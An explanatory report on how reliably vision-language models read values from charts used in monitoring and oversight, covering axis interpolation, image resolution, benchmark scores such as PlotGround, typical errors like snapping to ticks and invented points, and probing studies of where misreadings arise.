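# Can multimodal AI systems reliably read the quantitative charts used in oversight?

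## How charts carry numbers and how models read them

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so a user can show one a chart and ask a question about it. This makes them useful to overseers, the people responsible for noticing and acting on problems in a piece of software, a power plant or an AI system in training. Overseers rely on monitoring data, which are measurements taken over time that show whether a system is behaving as it should. They mostly see these data as charts, often several on one screen, called a dashboard. Some overseers now give the dashboard to a model and ask what it shows.

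*Introducing Faultline* (2026), from the software company Chatwoot, describes an on-call engineer who is alerted that a database's processor load has jumped to 94% and has to find out why. Collecting the evidence from six monitoring tools and about ten browser tabs takes around half an hour. During a run of incidents in early 2026, Chatwoot's engineers began pasting screenshots from two of the tools into Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude would read the graphs, connect a jump in response times with a software release 20 minutes earlier, and point to the change in the code. The team later replaced the screenshots with an agent (a model that acts in several steps) that fetches the measurements directly from the tools. They say the agent gives them a starting point but sometimes pursues the wrong explanation. They published no count of right and wrong readings for either method.

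Papapanagiotou (2025), in *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, presented a similar agent at Amazon, which reads a picture of a dashboard made with the charting software Grafana. In the example on the slides, an engineer sees requests drop for 10 minutes right after a deployment, while the agent reports a 12-minute drop from the same dashboard. The tests Papapanagiotou lists check whether the agent's answer contains an expected word such as "drop" and whether a second model judges that it identified the drop, so both the 10-minute and 12-minute answers would pass.

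Grafana also offers its own assistant, and its documentation includes a sample request to explain what a panel of transaction rates shows. Other systems work from the data rather than from an image of a chart. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM software in which agents query the data and draw the dashboard themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers gave agents notably more work monitoring runs in August 2026 than in January. Agents can do this work from charts or from the numbers behind them.

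### From numbers to marks

Charting software places every mark by a rule. The ggplot2 book's *Scales and guides*, a chapter on a popular plotting package, defines a scale as a function from data to a visual property, and the axis or legend as its inverse, which converts the visual property back into data. Suppose the software puts 0 requests per second at pixel row 500 of an image, counting from the top, and 1,000 at row 100. Each request per second takes up 0.4 pixels, so a rate of 700 lands on row 220. A reader who finds a point on row 220 reverses the rule. The point is 280 pixels above zero, and 280 divided by 0.4 is 700 requests per second.

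Line charts and scatterplots use position in this way. Bars add length, measured from a baseline. A dial uses angle. If the needle sweeps 240 degrees for pressures from 0 to 120, each unit of pressure turns it by 2 degrees. A heatmap uses colour, usually with darker cells for higher values, so the reader has to judge each colour's intensity against a legend. *Chartist* (2025), which models how people's eyes move over charts, treats this as a source of ambiguity.

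Some of these encodings are easier to read than others. *EncQA* (Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites Cleveland and McGill's finding that people judge ratios most precisely by position, and later evidence that colour works better for estimating a rough average over many values. The study tested nine vision-language models on synthetic charts that posed the same tasks in different encodings. Accuracy varied significantly between encodings of the same task, and for many combinations of task and encoding, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

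### Reading one value

Take a panel with the response times of three online services, and the question of how slow the checkout service was at 14:20. A careful reader goes through six steps:

1. Find the series. The legend links each service to a colour or line style, and the reader matches one of them to a line in the plot.
2. Find the mark, here the point on that line directly above 14:20.
3. Find the axis that belongs to the series. Some panels have two, with milliseconds on the left and errors per minute on the right.
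4. Locate the ticks on either side of the mark. A tick is a marked position on an axis, usually with a number beside it.
5. Interpolate, which means working out the value between the two ticks from the position of the mark.
6. Attach the unit, including any "k" for thousands or "ms" for milliseconds.

Earlier chart-reading software did much of this explicitly. The pipeline in *Towards an efficient framework for Data Extraction from Chart Images* (2021) matches each mark to a series by comparing its visual features with those of each legend entry. It takes the tick positions and values from an earlier stage, calculates the size of one unit on the axis, and interpolates the mark's value. When such a pipeline gives a wrong answer, an engineer can check which stage failed. A vision-language model takes the picture and the question and returns an answer, but it doesn't necessarily follow these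 steps in order.

The mistakes differ in size. Someone who follows the wrong line gets a correct value for the wrong service, while someone who takes seconds for milliseconds is off by a factor of a thousand. Researchers who want to study the middle steps therefore simplify the others. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) asks for the exact whole-number value of a bar identified by its series and label. The bars have meaningless made-up names, the axis runs from zero to 60 or below, the major ticks come every 5 or 10 units, and there are no gridlines or decorations.

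Interpolation depends on the kind of axis. Let a and b be the values of the ticks below and above the mark, and let f be the fraction of the distance from a to b at which the mark lies. On a linear axis equal distances stand for equal differences, so

value = a + f(b − a)

On a logarithmic (log) axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Engineers choose such an axis when a quantity spans several powers of ten, for example response times between one millisecond and ten seconds. Position now follows the logarithm of the value. The reader has to interpolate between log a and log b, and converting the result back gives

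value = a(b/a)^f

For a mark 40% of the way from 100 to 1,000, the log formula gives 100 × 10^0.4, or about 251. The linear formula gives 100 + 0.4 × 900 = 460, which is 83% too high. Between one power of ten and the next, linear reading always gives too high a value, with a maximum error of 86% about a third of the way up. Minor ticks reduce this error. If the axis also has ticks at 200 and 300, reading linearly between them gives 256, only 2% too high.

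Small errors in position also affect readings differently on the two axes. On a linear axis from 0 to 1,000, misplacing the mark by 2% of the axis always changes the reading by 20 units, which is about 2% of a value of 900 but 40% of a value of 50. On a log axis, the same percentage error results wherever the mark is. Misplacing it by 2% of the distance between 100 and 1,000 changes the reading by nearly 5%. In *PlotGround*, a test on figures from biology preprints, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that log axes caused frequent errors among the answers they inspected. In one case the true value was 252.59 and the answer was 300, about 19% too high, though on a log axis the two values are separated by only 7.5% of the distance between 100 and 1,000.

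### What happens to the image inside a model

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts that most vision-language models share: a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection between them. The encoder usually cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of a line can also carry information about what surrounds it. The connection converts the adjusted vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors in the format the language model uses for pieces of text.

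*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 compresses an image. The model divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain. Each token covers an area 56 pixels wide and 56 high. On a chart whose vertical axis is 700 pixels long, that height is 8% of the axis. A token is a long vector, so it can still hold a line's position within its area, but only if the encoder has learned to preserve that position during training. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less at this stage. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connecting part merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token.

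The language model writes its answer one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. *DEL* (2026) explains that it produces numbers in the same way. Standard training scores the model only on the probability it gave to the correct token. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) points out that this treats all wrong number tokens as equally wrong. If the correct digit is 2, a model that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3 receives the same penalty as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 9. Some researchers add a second penalty that grows with numerical distance, which would be 0.5 for the first model and 3.5 for the second. Standard training lacks this penalty, but models can still learn from the examples they see that 250 is a better guess than 900 when the correct value is close to 250. Researchers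 look inside the model to study where a misreading arises between the encoder and the final text.

Image resolution matters because many services shrink large images before the model processes them. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation specifies one visual token per 28 × 28 pixels and sets limits on the image's longer side and number of tokens. OpenAI's documentation specifies patches of 32 × 32 pixels, with limits that depend on the model and a user-selected "detail" setting. The table applies these rules to a screenshot of a 3840 × 2160 monitor on which one chart has a plotting area 300 pixels high. The last column gives the change in value from one pixel to the next, assuming a log axis from 1 to 10,000.

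| Model and setting | Screenshot after resizing | Height of the plotting area | One pixel on the log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 3840 × 2160 | 300 pixels | 3% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 201 pixels | 5% |
| Earlier Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 114 pixels | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 40 pixels | 26% |

The last column is a rough guide, not a hard limit, because shading at the edges of a line can reveal its position to less than a pixel. Still, the amount of detail that reaches a model from the same screen can vary greatly, and the engineer who pasted the screenshot may never notice. Cropping the screenshot to the one chart avoids most of the loss. Anthropic also warns that Claude's coordinates are approximate and advises users to verify them. OpenAI says its models struggle with precise localisation and with graphs that have varying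 colours or line styles.

Enlarging an image does not always help a model read it. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged images or surrounded them with blank space and repeated the same questions, using open models such as LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2 and several generations of Qwen. They describe three ways detail can be lost: the service or model may shrink an image that exceeds its limit, the border between two patches may cut through something important, or the number of tokens may grow so large that the language model spreads its attention too thinly. Several models improved when the image grew by half and got worse when it grew further. Blank space on two sides lowered accuracy by at most 10%, while stretching the canvas in only one direction lowered it by 5–18%, even though this added fewer tokens.

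Shrinking an image does little harm to a model's accuracy until the detail it needs is lost. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), a test of optimisation problems posed partly as images, three models averaged 16.1% accuracy at full size, 16.8% at 0.8 times the width and height, 11.0% at 0.4 times and 2.4% at 0.2 times. The images are not specifically charts, and accuracy could start to drop at a different size when a model has to read a thin line on a crowded dashboard.

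### What oversight asks of a reading

Overseers usually want a number in order to answer a further question. *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel* (Maddi, Naval and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what people who run networks, sensors and online shops ask about their data: whether a measurement spiked, how long something lasted, and how much time passed between a crossed threshold and the need for maintenance. To answer such questions, a reader may have to get five things right: the value, which side of a threshold it falls on, the direction of change, the timing of a change, and whether anything is abnormal.

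Tests usually score a value reading by its relative error, which is the distance between the reading and the true value divided by the true value. The largest error a test still counts as correct is its relative-error tolerance. Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 5%, following the older chart tests PlotQA and ChartQA, and also a stricter 2%. If the true value is 251, answers from about 239 to 264 pass at 5%, and answers from about 246 to 256 pass at 2%. The stricter tolerance lowered the accuracy of all sixteen models in their test by 11 to 24 percentage points.

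A threshold changes which reading errors are serious. If an alarm limit is 90% and the true load is 92%, a reading of 89% has a relative error of about 3% and passes the common test, but it wrongly places the load below the limit. If the true load is 40%, a reading of 50% fails the test even though it correctly places the load below the limit.

The direction of a change is often easier to read than the exact values, because a model can misread two values and still tell which is higher if its errors are smaller than the change or are in the same direction. Direction is harder to read for small drifts, which are also the changes an overseer is most likely to miss.

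To time an event on a chart, a model has to read the horizontal axis. Relative error isn't useful for clock times, so the natural measure is the error in minutes or seconds, and the achievable precision depends on the period the chart covers. On a panel 600 pixels wide that shows 24 hours, one pixel is 2.4 minutes, so the 10 and 12 minutes in the Amazon example differ by less than one pixel. If the same panel showed one hour, they would differ by 20 pixels. A difference of a few minutes can change where an engineer looks for the cause, because a drop that began before a deployment cannot have resulted from it.

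Judging whether a value is abnormal requires comparing it with something, and the chart may not show what to compare it with. Mukherjee and colleagues could define an outlier by a formula. They measured the range of the middle half of the data and placed the outlier three times that range beyond its edge, twice the conventional distance, so that it would stand out. But on a real dashboard, a load of 94% may be an emergency or a routine job that runs every night. For this reason, Chatwoot's engineers added private notes to their tool, so that a colleague can write that the nightly synchronisation was the cause last time.

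This difficulty remains even when a model has access to the exact numbers. Maddi and colleagues tested six agents that query the data without looking at a chart. The agents answered 73% of simple questions about totals and averages correctly, but only around 10% of those that required them to follow a sequence of events or recognise an incident. In one comparison, four agents were asked for the average delay on a faulty network link "during the incident". Three never worked out when the incident had taken place, and the fourth stopped with an error.

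## Reading single values from published scientific figures

Reading one value off a chart is the simplest request an overseer can make of a model. PlotGround, a test Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often models do this correctly on real figures. The figures come from bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. Many of the papers include the data tables behind their charts. The researchers showed each model a figure, asked for one number in it, and compared the answer with a value calculated from the table.

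### From preprints to questions

Zhang and colleagues started with 37,635 preprints from 2025 that had supplementary files, and kept the 10,540 whose files included at least one spreadsheet or similar table. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then read the manuscripts, captions and spreadsheets to match tables to figures. For each panel of a matched figure, it looked for a simple calculation, such as averaging certain rows, that would produce the plotted values from the table. It then applied the calculation and wrote a question about one of the values, using only labels visible in the figure. In one question, the task is to read the height of a bar at a menadione concentration of 500 ppm on an axis showing food consumption in grams, and the answer is 0.098525.

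Only 3,894 of 22,541 panels passed the recipe stage. The agent rejected some because they required a specialised analysis, some because either of two table columns could have been the plotted one, and some because the exact values were printed beside the marks, so the question would have tested text reading instead.

Four human reviewers then divided up all 1,205 candidate questions and measured each value with WebPlotDigitizer, a program in which the user identifies known points on the axes and then clicks on the mark to be read. They sent 131 questions to a fifth reviewer, either because the measurement differed from the calculated answer by more than 2% or because they could not tell which mark the question referred to. The fifth reviewer went back to the source data, corrected some recipes and dropped the questions that remained doubtful. This left 1,119 questions from 1,066 papers.

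The check also shows roughly how accurately a person can read values with a measuring program. On the first attempt, the reviewers came within 2% of the calculated answer for 1,074 of the 1,205 candidates (89%). Some of the other 131 had wrong calculated answers or unreadable targets, so the reviewers' accuracy was probably higher.

Eight of the dropped questions came from figures that did not match their own data. In one, the table listed 8.28 but the bar ended at about 7.7. Answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, matched the figure in all eight cases, which is good evidence that the model was reading the image.

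### Scores at two tolerances

Each model received the whole figure, usually with several panels, at no more than 1,600 pixels on the longer side. The models were prompted to work step by step and finish with a number, or with "null" if they had no answer. None of the sixteen models ever answered "null", so an overseer who receives a number can't assume that the model would have declined if the chart had been unreadable.

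| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% | Cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.1% | 66.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.8% | 65.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 77.9% | 57.7% | 2.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 55.6% | 0.63 |
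| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash (Alibaba) | 64.4% | 42.6% | 0.22 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 8.37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.11 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 50.3% | 32.0% | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.3% | 33.8% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% | 0.26 |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was off by more than 5% on one question in eight and by more than 2% on about one in four. Claude Opus 5 was off by more than 5% almost twice as often, and the weakest model, an experimental version from DeepSeek, on more than two thirds of the questions. With 1,119 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of a little over two points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. The choice of model still matters a great deal, because the best and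 worst scores are 59 points apart.

A report to an overseer often contains several readings. If each reading had an independent 87.5% chance of being within 5%, a report with ten readings would have all of them within 5% only 26% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult charts, which would raise that share, but a long report from even the best of these models is still likely to contain a wrong number.

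Price is a poor guide to accuracy. Kimi K3 cost 74 times as much per question as GPT-5.6 Luna and scored 21 points lower. It also wrote an average of 5,545 tokens per question, while GPT-5.6 Terra reached 82.1% with 231. These results compare different models, each at its default settings, so they don't show whether a given model would read figures more accurately if it reasoned for longer.

Scores also depended on the type of chart. Among the five most common types, every model scored lowest on either scatter plots or volcano plots. A volcano plot shows thousands of genes as dots, with the size of each gene's change on the horizontal axis and its statistical significance on the vertical axis. The model has to find one labelled dot among the others before it can read a value, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes these charts hard.

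Volcano plots also show how much the strictness of a percentage tolerance depends on the unit. Their vertical axis usually gives the negative logarithm of a probability. The answer to one question is 46.86, and a reading that is off by 5% passes, even though the corresponding probability is off by a factor of about 220. The same applies to monitoring charts in decibels, which are also logarithmic.

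### Snapping to ticks

When Zhang and colleagues looked through wrong answers, they noticed that models often gave the value of a labelled tick when the mark lay somewhere else. In their example, a horizontal bar chart has ticks at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one bar, with a true value of 4.99, clearly extends past the last tick. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4, which is 20% too low. Three answered 5, one answered 4.2 and one 4.5. The other three were further off, with answers as high as 40.

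The researchers think models locate the mark relative to the nearest tick and then report that tick or a round number close to it. If so, accuracy depends partly on whether the true value happens to fall near a tick or round number. The same eight answers would have been correct if the bar had ended at 4.02. Even the three answers of 5 could have been produced in this way, because the next tick would have been at 5.

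This error is a problem for oversight because the most important values are often the extremes. A model that stops at the last labelled tick will understate a peak that goes past it. Alarm limits also tend to be round numbers, so if a model reports a load of 93% as 90%, the overseer can't tell whether the load has crossed a 90% limit.

The evidence for snapping consists of selected examples. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many errors fit the pattern or compare accuracy on marks near ticks with accuracy on marks between them.

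A controlled test provides some indirect support. Song, Efat and Tavanapong (2026), in *Assessing Y-Axis Influence*, drew charts of the same data with 3, 6 or 11 labelled ticks on the vertical axis and asked six models to turn them into tables. They measured each error against the distance between labelled ticks and gave no credit for errors of a fifth of that distance or more. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83 out of 100 with six ticks and 42 with three. All six models did worst with three ticks, even though the scoring was more lenient on those charts because the ticks were further apart and the same misreading lost fewer points. We would expect this result if models rely heavily on the labelled values, though it may just be harder to judge a position in a wide gap. The researchers ran the test in September 2025, on models that are now old.

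### Why log axes are unforgiving

Log axes were the other frequent source of error among the answers that Zhang and colleagues inspected, though again they did not count the cases. Models generally recognised that the axis was logarithmic but went wrong when converting a position between two ticks into a value. The answer of 300 for a true value of 252.59 fits this description, since a linear reading between 100 and 1,000 would have given a much higher number. Snapping may also have played a part, because 300 is a round number and log axes often have a minor tick there.

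A calculation in pixels shows how little room for error a log axis leaves. Suppose a panel is 480 pixels high and covers four powers of ten, so that each factor of ten takes up 120 pixels. A reading that is 5% too high is then misplaced by

120 × log₁₀(1.05) ≈ 2.5 pixels

and one that is 2% too high by

120 × log₁₀(1.02) ≈ 1 pixel

The answer of 300 would be about 9 pixels from the true position, less than 2% of the panel's height, and the two positions would look almost the same to a person glancing at the chart. But if the chart showed response times and the limit were 280 milliseconds, the answer would falsely indicate a breach.

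On a linear axis of the same height, the room for error depends on the value:

| True value, as a share of the top of the axis | Room for a 5% error, linear axis | Room for a 5% error, log axis |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21.6 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 50% | 12 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 10% | 2.4 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 1% | 0.2 pixels | 2.5 pixels |

A log axis requires more precise reading than a linear axis for values above roughly a tenth of the maximum, which is where the marks of interest lie on most linear charts. It requires less precision for very small values, which is one reason engineers use it.

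Snapping to tick marks also reduces accuracy on a log axis. If the true values are spread evenly along the axis, a reader who always reports the nearest minor tick, such as 200, 300 or 400, will be within 5% about 39% of the time and within 2% about 16% of the time. So a model can earn a fair amount of credit on such charts without interpolating.

Few researchers have changed only the type of axis and measured the effect. *Unraveling the Truth* (Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai et al., 2024) redrew charts from an existing test, altering one feature at a time, and counted answers within 5% as correct. On simple charts, with questions that mostly asked for a single value, switching from a standard axis to a log axis lowered accuracy from 73% to 42% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 54% to 14% for the open model InternLM-XComposer2. GPT-4o fell from 43% to 36%, which could be chance with only 100 questions.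 On questions that needed several steps, Gemini rose from 73% to 78% while GPT-4o fell from 61% to 21%. Both models scored above 90% on the single-value questions when the values were printed on the bars, so most of their errors on those questions came from estimating values by position.

These models are two years old, and there is little newer evidence on log axes. *ChartAttack* (2026), a study of misleading charts, reports that inappropriate log scales substantially reduced the accuracy of some open models, including InternVL-3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

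Even a change from one linear scale to another can cause a small model to misread a chart. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which read about 97% of its plain bar charts exactly right. The researchers then made pairs of charts that differed in one respect. The models read both charts in a pair correctly about 95% of the time when the difference was the height of a bar, the legend or the labels below the bars. When only the scale of the vertical axis differed, this fell to 72% for Qwen2.5-VL and 85% for InternVL3.5.

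Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, gave five models charts with many points and asked for the coordinates of each point. They measured errors as a share of the axis range, using the logarithm of the value on log axes, so their results can be compared with the pixel calculation. On scatter plots from biomedical papers, GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent model, placed 27% of its points no more than 1% of the axis range away from a real marker, 55% no more than 2% away and 89% no more than 5% away.

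A point placed within 5% of the axis range can still have a very inaccurate value if the axis is logarithmic. On a log axis that covers four powers of ten, a point placed too high by 5% of the range has a value 58% too high. An error of 2% of the range makes the value 20% too high, and an error of 1% makes it nearly 10% too high. The results on real charts probably understate the model's accuracy, because people had annotated only some of the points in dense clouds. On synthetic charts with complete data, Luna placed 56% of its points within 1% of the range and 84% within 2%. With the same placement errors on a log axis covering four powers of ten, a large share of the values would still be off by more than 5%.

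### Spikes, zeros and long numbers

Overseers often want a whole series of values. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models extract such series, using 3,600 charts with 33,757 values. They gave each model a table with the right headings and empty cells, and asked it to fill in the numbers from a chart without printed values.

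The researchers first ran a small experiment to find out where the difficulty lay. They drew 50 charts twice, with and without the values printed on them, and gave both versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its average error was under 2% with printed values and over 7% without them. Asking for one value at a time rather than the full table made almost no difference.

In the main test, GLM-4.5V had the lowest average error of the existing models, at 5.9% of the largest value in the chart. On the same measure, the average error was 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.5% for GPT-4.1. For a value one tenth as large as the maximum, an error of 5.9% of the maximum is 59% of the value itself. All three models date from 2025.

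He and colleagues also describe the situations in which models typically failed. They too worked from examples and give no frequencies, but overseers will recognise three of the situations.

Models often gave wrong values where a line chart changed suddenly, either repeating the previous value or smoothing the line as if the trend had continued. One practitioner the researchers interviewed had also seen a model enter the same value in several consecutive cells. Overseers are usually looking for spikes and drops, so a model that makes this error may leave the event out of its report.

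Models made errors on bars of zero height and on the bars that followed, because they tended to fill the empty place with a value similar to its neighbours. In a chart of requests per minute, a zero may mean that the service is down.

Models often got the number of digits wrong when axis values exceeded 100,000, and each extra or missing digit changes the reading by a factor of ten. Song and colleagues measured a similar effect by multiplying the same data by powers of ten. GPT-4o's average error rose from about 4 minor ticks with eight-digit numbers to 13 with ten-digit numbers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 1.2 to 0.6. Values on a chart of memory in bytes can easily reach eleven digits.

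Most dashboards abbreviate such long numbers, for example to 20K or 5M, but this does not necessarily help. In Song and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 83 to 47 with abbreviated labels. It rose to 61 when the researchers typed the tick values into the prompt.

Goel and colleagues also found that all five models became less accurate over the course of a long answer. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 61% of the points in the first quarter of the answer were within 2% of a real marker, compared with 49% in the last quarter. Because models write points from left to right, the decline could also occur if the right side of the chart were harder to read. To test this, the researchers told Luna to start from the right. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.7% on the right side and fell from 60.9% to 58.2% on the left. The order of writing therefore seems to account for part of the decline. On a monitoring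 chart, the latest measurements are on the right, so a model that transcribes the whole chart from left to right will reach them last.

The models also invented points. The researchers left a rectangle empty in each of 60 synthetic scatter plots, and every model reported some points inside these rectangles. GPT-5.6 Luna put only 9 points there across all the charts, but 651 when the prompt set a minimum number of points for the answer. A gap in monitoring data can mean that a sensor has stopped reporting, and asking for a complete series may encourage a model to fill the gap.

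Training can reduce some of these errors. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL first to give the coordinates of a single mark on an otherwise empty chart, then on charts paired with their tables. Its average error fell from 16.0% to 4.9%, lower than that of any larger model in the test. Much of the test used charts from the same generator as the training data, which gave this model an advantage. After training, its average error was highest on line charts, at 7.9%.

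### Results from newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models than those in PlotGround, and the newer models do better on at least one demanding chart test. The page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI tax agents, includes a leaderboard for Chartography, the company's test of specialised charts such as survival curves, contour maps and the frequency plots that engineers use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on PlotGround, scores 45% on Chartography, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Other recent models score lower, with GPT-6 Sol at 53.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.2%.

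Chartography's questions require field knowledge and several steps of reasoning as well as accurate reading, so these scores can't be converted into a rate of misread values. They do make it likely that GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon would exceed the PlotGround scores in the table, though it is hard to guess by how much, particularly at the 2% tolerance.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) covers scientific images more broadly and lets models run code and inspect the image with tools. In November 2026, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the 161 tasks (64%) correctly on all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101. Models from the newest families still made mistakes, often after inspecting an image at length.

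### From biology figures to monitoring charts

PlotGround's questions are easier than reading a typical mark in the same figures. The agent that wrote them chose the clearest mark in each panel, preferring large marks with space around them. It also read each mark and discarded the question if its reading was off by 15% or more. This check was meant to catch figures paired with the wrong table, but it would also have removed some marks that are hard for a model to read. A model that misreads one in eight of the remaining marks will probably misread a larger share on a crowded chart.

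Most monitoring charts are line charts, but only 86 of the 1,119 questions are about line charts. Song and colleagues drew the same data as lines, dots and bars, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72 on the line charts and 82 on each of the other two types. The number of series mattered more. Across all three chart types, the model's score fell from 88 with one or two series to 67 with five or six. A panel that shows the load of six servers as six crossing lines has both difficulties.

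In other ways, a monitoring chart may be easier to read. Many figures in PlotGround have several panels in different styles, and the model has to find the right one. An engineer can crop a screenshot to a single chart and set up the dashboard with more labelled ticks, unabbreviated numbers, and a linear axis where the range allows it. The controlled tests suggest that each of these changes would have helped at least some of the older models. Printing the latest value on the chart would help most, since models read printed numbers far better than they judge positions.

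Models seem to read engineering plots about as accurately as biology figures, getting around 80% of values right to within a few per cent. *PlotChain* (2026) asked for quantities such as a cutoff frequency or the height of a peak, and allowed errors about as large as a person would make when reading a plot. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each read 80% of the values correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 78%.

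This accuracy is enough when the true value is far from the overseer's alarm limit. Close to the limit, a reading may need to be accurate to within about 2%. On PlotGround, even GPT-5.6 Sol missed that tolerance on 26% of questions.

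## Where the misreading arises inside the model

A wrong reading can arise at three points inside a model. In a seeing error, the model loses the mark's position. In a converting error, it retains the position but converts it to the wrong number. In a binding error, it attaches a number to the wrong thing, for example by reporting the value of a neighbouring line.

Suppose a chart shows a checkout service's response time peaking at 252 milliseconds, between ticks at 200 and 300, and a model reports 300. The model may have placed the peak too high (a seeing error), placed it correctly but reported the nearest tick (a converting error), or followed the line for the search service, which was at 300 at that moment (a binding error). The overseer gets the same number in each case, but the remedies differ. Cropping the image may prevent a seeing error, extra tick labels may prevent a converting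 error, and clearer line labels may prevent a binding error.

Wrong answers alone rarely show which error occurred. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) had models turn 1,000 charts of World Bank data into tables and sorted the errors. GPT-5.1 lost 22.8 points out of 100 to wrong values, 10.1 to data points that were not in the chart, and at most 1.4 to wrong labels. The small loss from wrong labels doesn't rule out binding errors, because a table that swaps two countries' values still has correct labels, and the scoring would count the swap as a value error.

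*Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) has a similar gap in its catalogue of errors. It treats an answer of 40 for a point level with 50 as a sign of poor visual perception, although a model could locate the point correctly and misjudge the scale. To separate the three errors, researchers either examine the vectors inside the model or design charts on which a particular error produces a predictable wrong answer.

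### Correct positions behind wrong answers

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) looked inside three open models using a test called FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding). It has 768 synthetic scatter plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. Each point has its own combination of colour and shape, so a question can refer to "the red star". Both axes run from 0 to 8 with a labelled tick at every whole number, and every point has whole-number coordinates, so a reader never has to interpolate.

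The 3,968 questions cover five tasks: counting the points, giving the coordinates of one point, finding the distance between two points, identifying the point with the highest or lowest value on an axis, and giving the average position of all the points. InternVL3 (14 billion parameters) answered 69% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) 56% and Llama 3.2 (11 billion) 55%. All three models always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 points correctly.

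Llama and InternVL3 often listed the points' coordinates before calculating an answer, so the researchers asked each model for a full list. Llama's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA's peaked at 60% and also fell to 20%, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

The researchers then used probes to test whether the models contained the correct coordinates anywhere. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged. Each probe received the visual encoder's vectors for a whole plot and predicted the coordinates of one object, such as the red square. The researchers trained the probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others, with combinations of x and y that weren't in the training plots. The encoder probes got every test position right in all three models, so the encoder had kept the information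 even when the model went on to give wrong coordinates.

Probes were less accurate on the language model than on the encoder. Accuracy rose gradually through Llama's layers without reaching the encoder's level, dropped sharply in LLaVA, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the main problem was in passing information from the encoder to the language model.

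The encoder result is good evidence against errors in seeing these plots, but weaker evidence about where the conversion fails. A probe receives the patches in a fixed order, and the axes never change, so it can learn the conversion without reading the axis, for example that a red square in a certain patch always has an x-value of 5. The encoder probes also received vectors for the whole image, while the language-model probes received only those for the words of the prompt. Lower accuracy on the word vectors therefore does not prove that the image information had disappeared from the rest of the model.

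Another experiment also suggests that reading coordinates was a bottleneck. When the researchers put the correct coordinates into the prompt, Llama and LLaVA improved substantially on the five basic tasks. Giving a model the coordinates it had read itself helped little or made its results worse. InternVL3, which could already read the points, improved little with the correct coordinates. Even with them, scores were not perfect. Llama's answers about distances did not improve, probably because it also made mistakes with squares and square roots.

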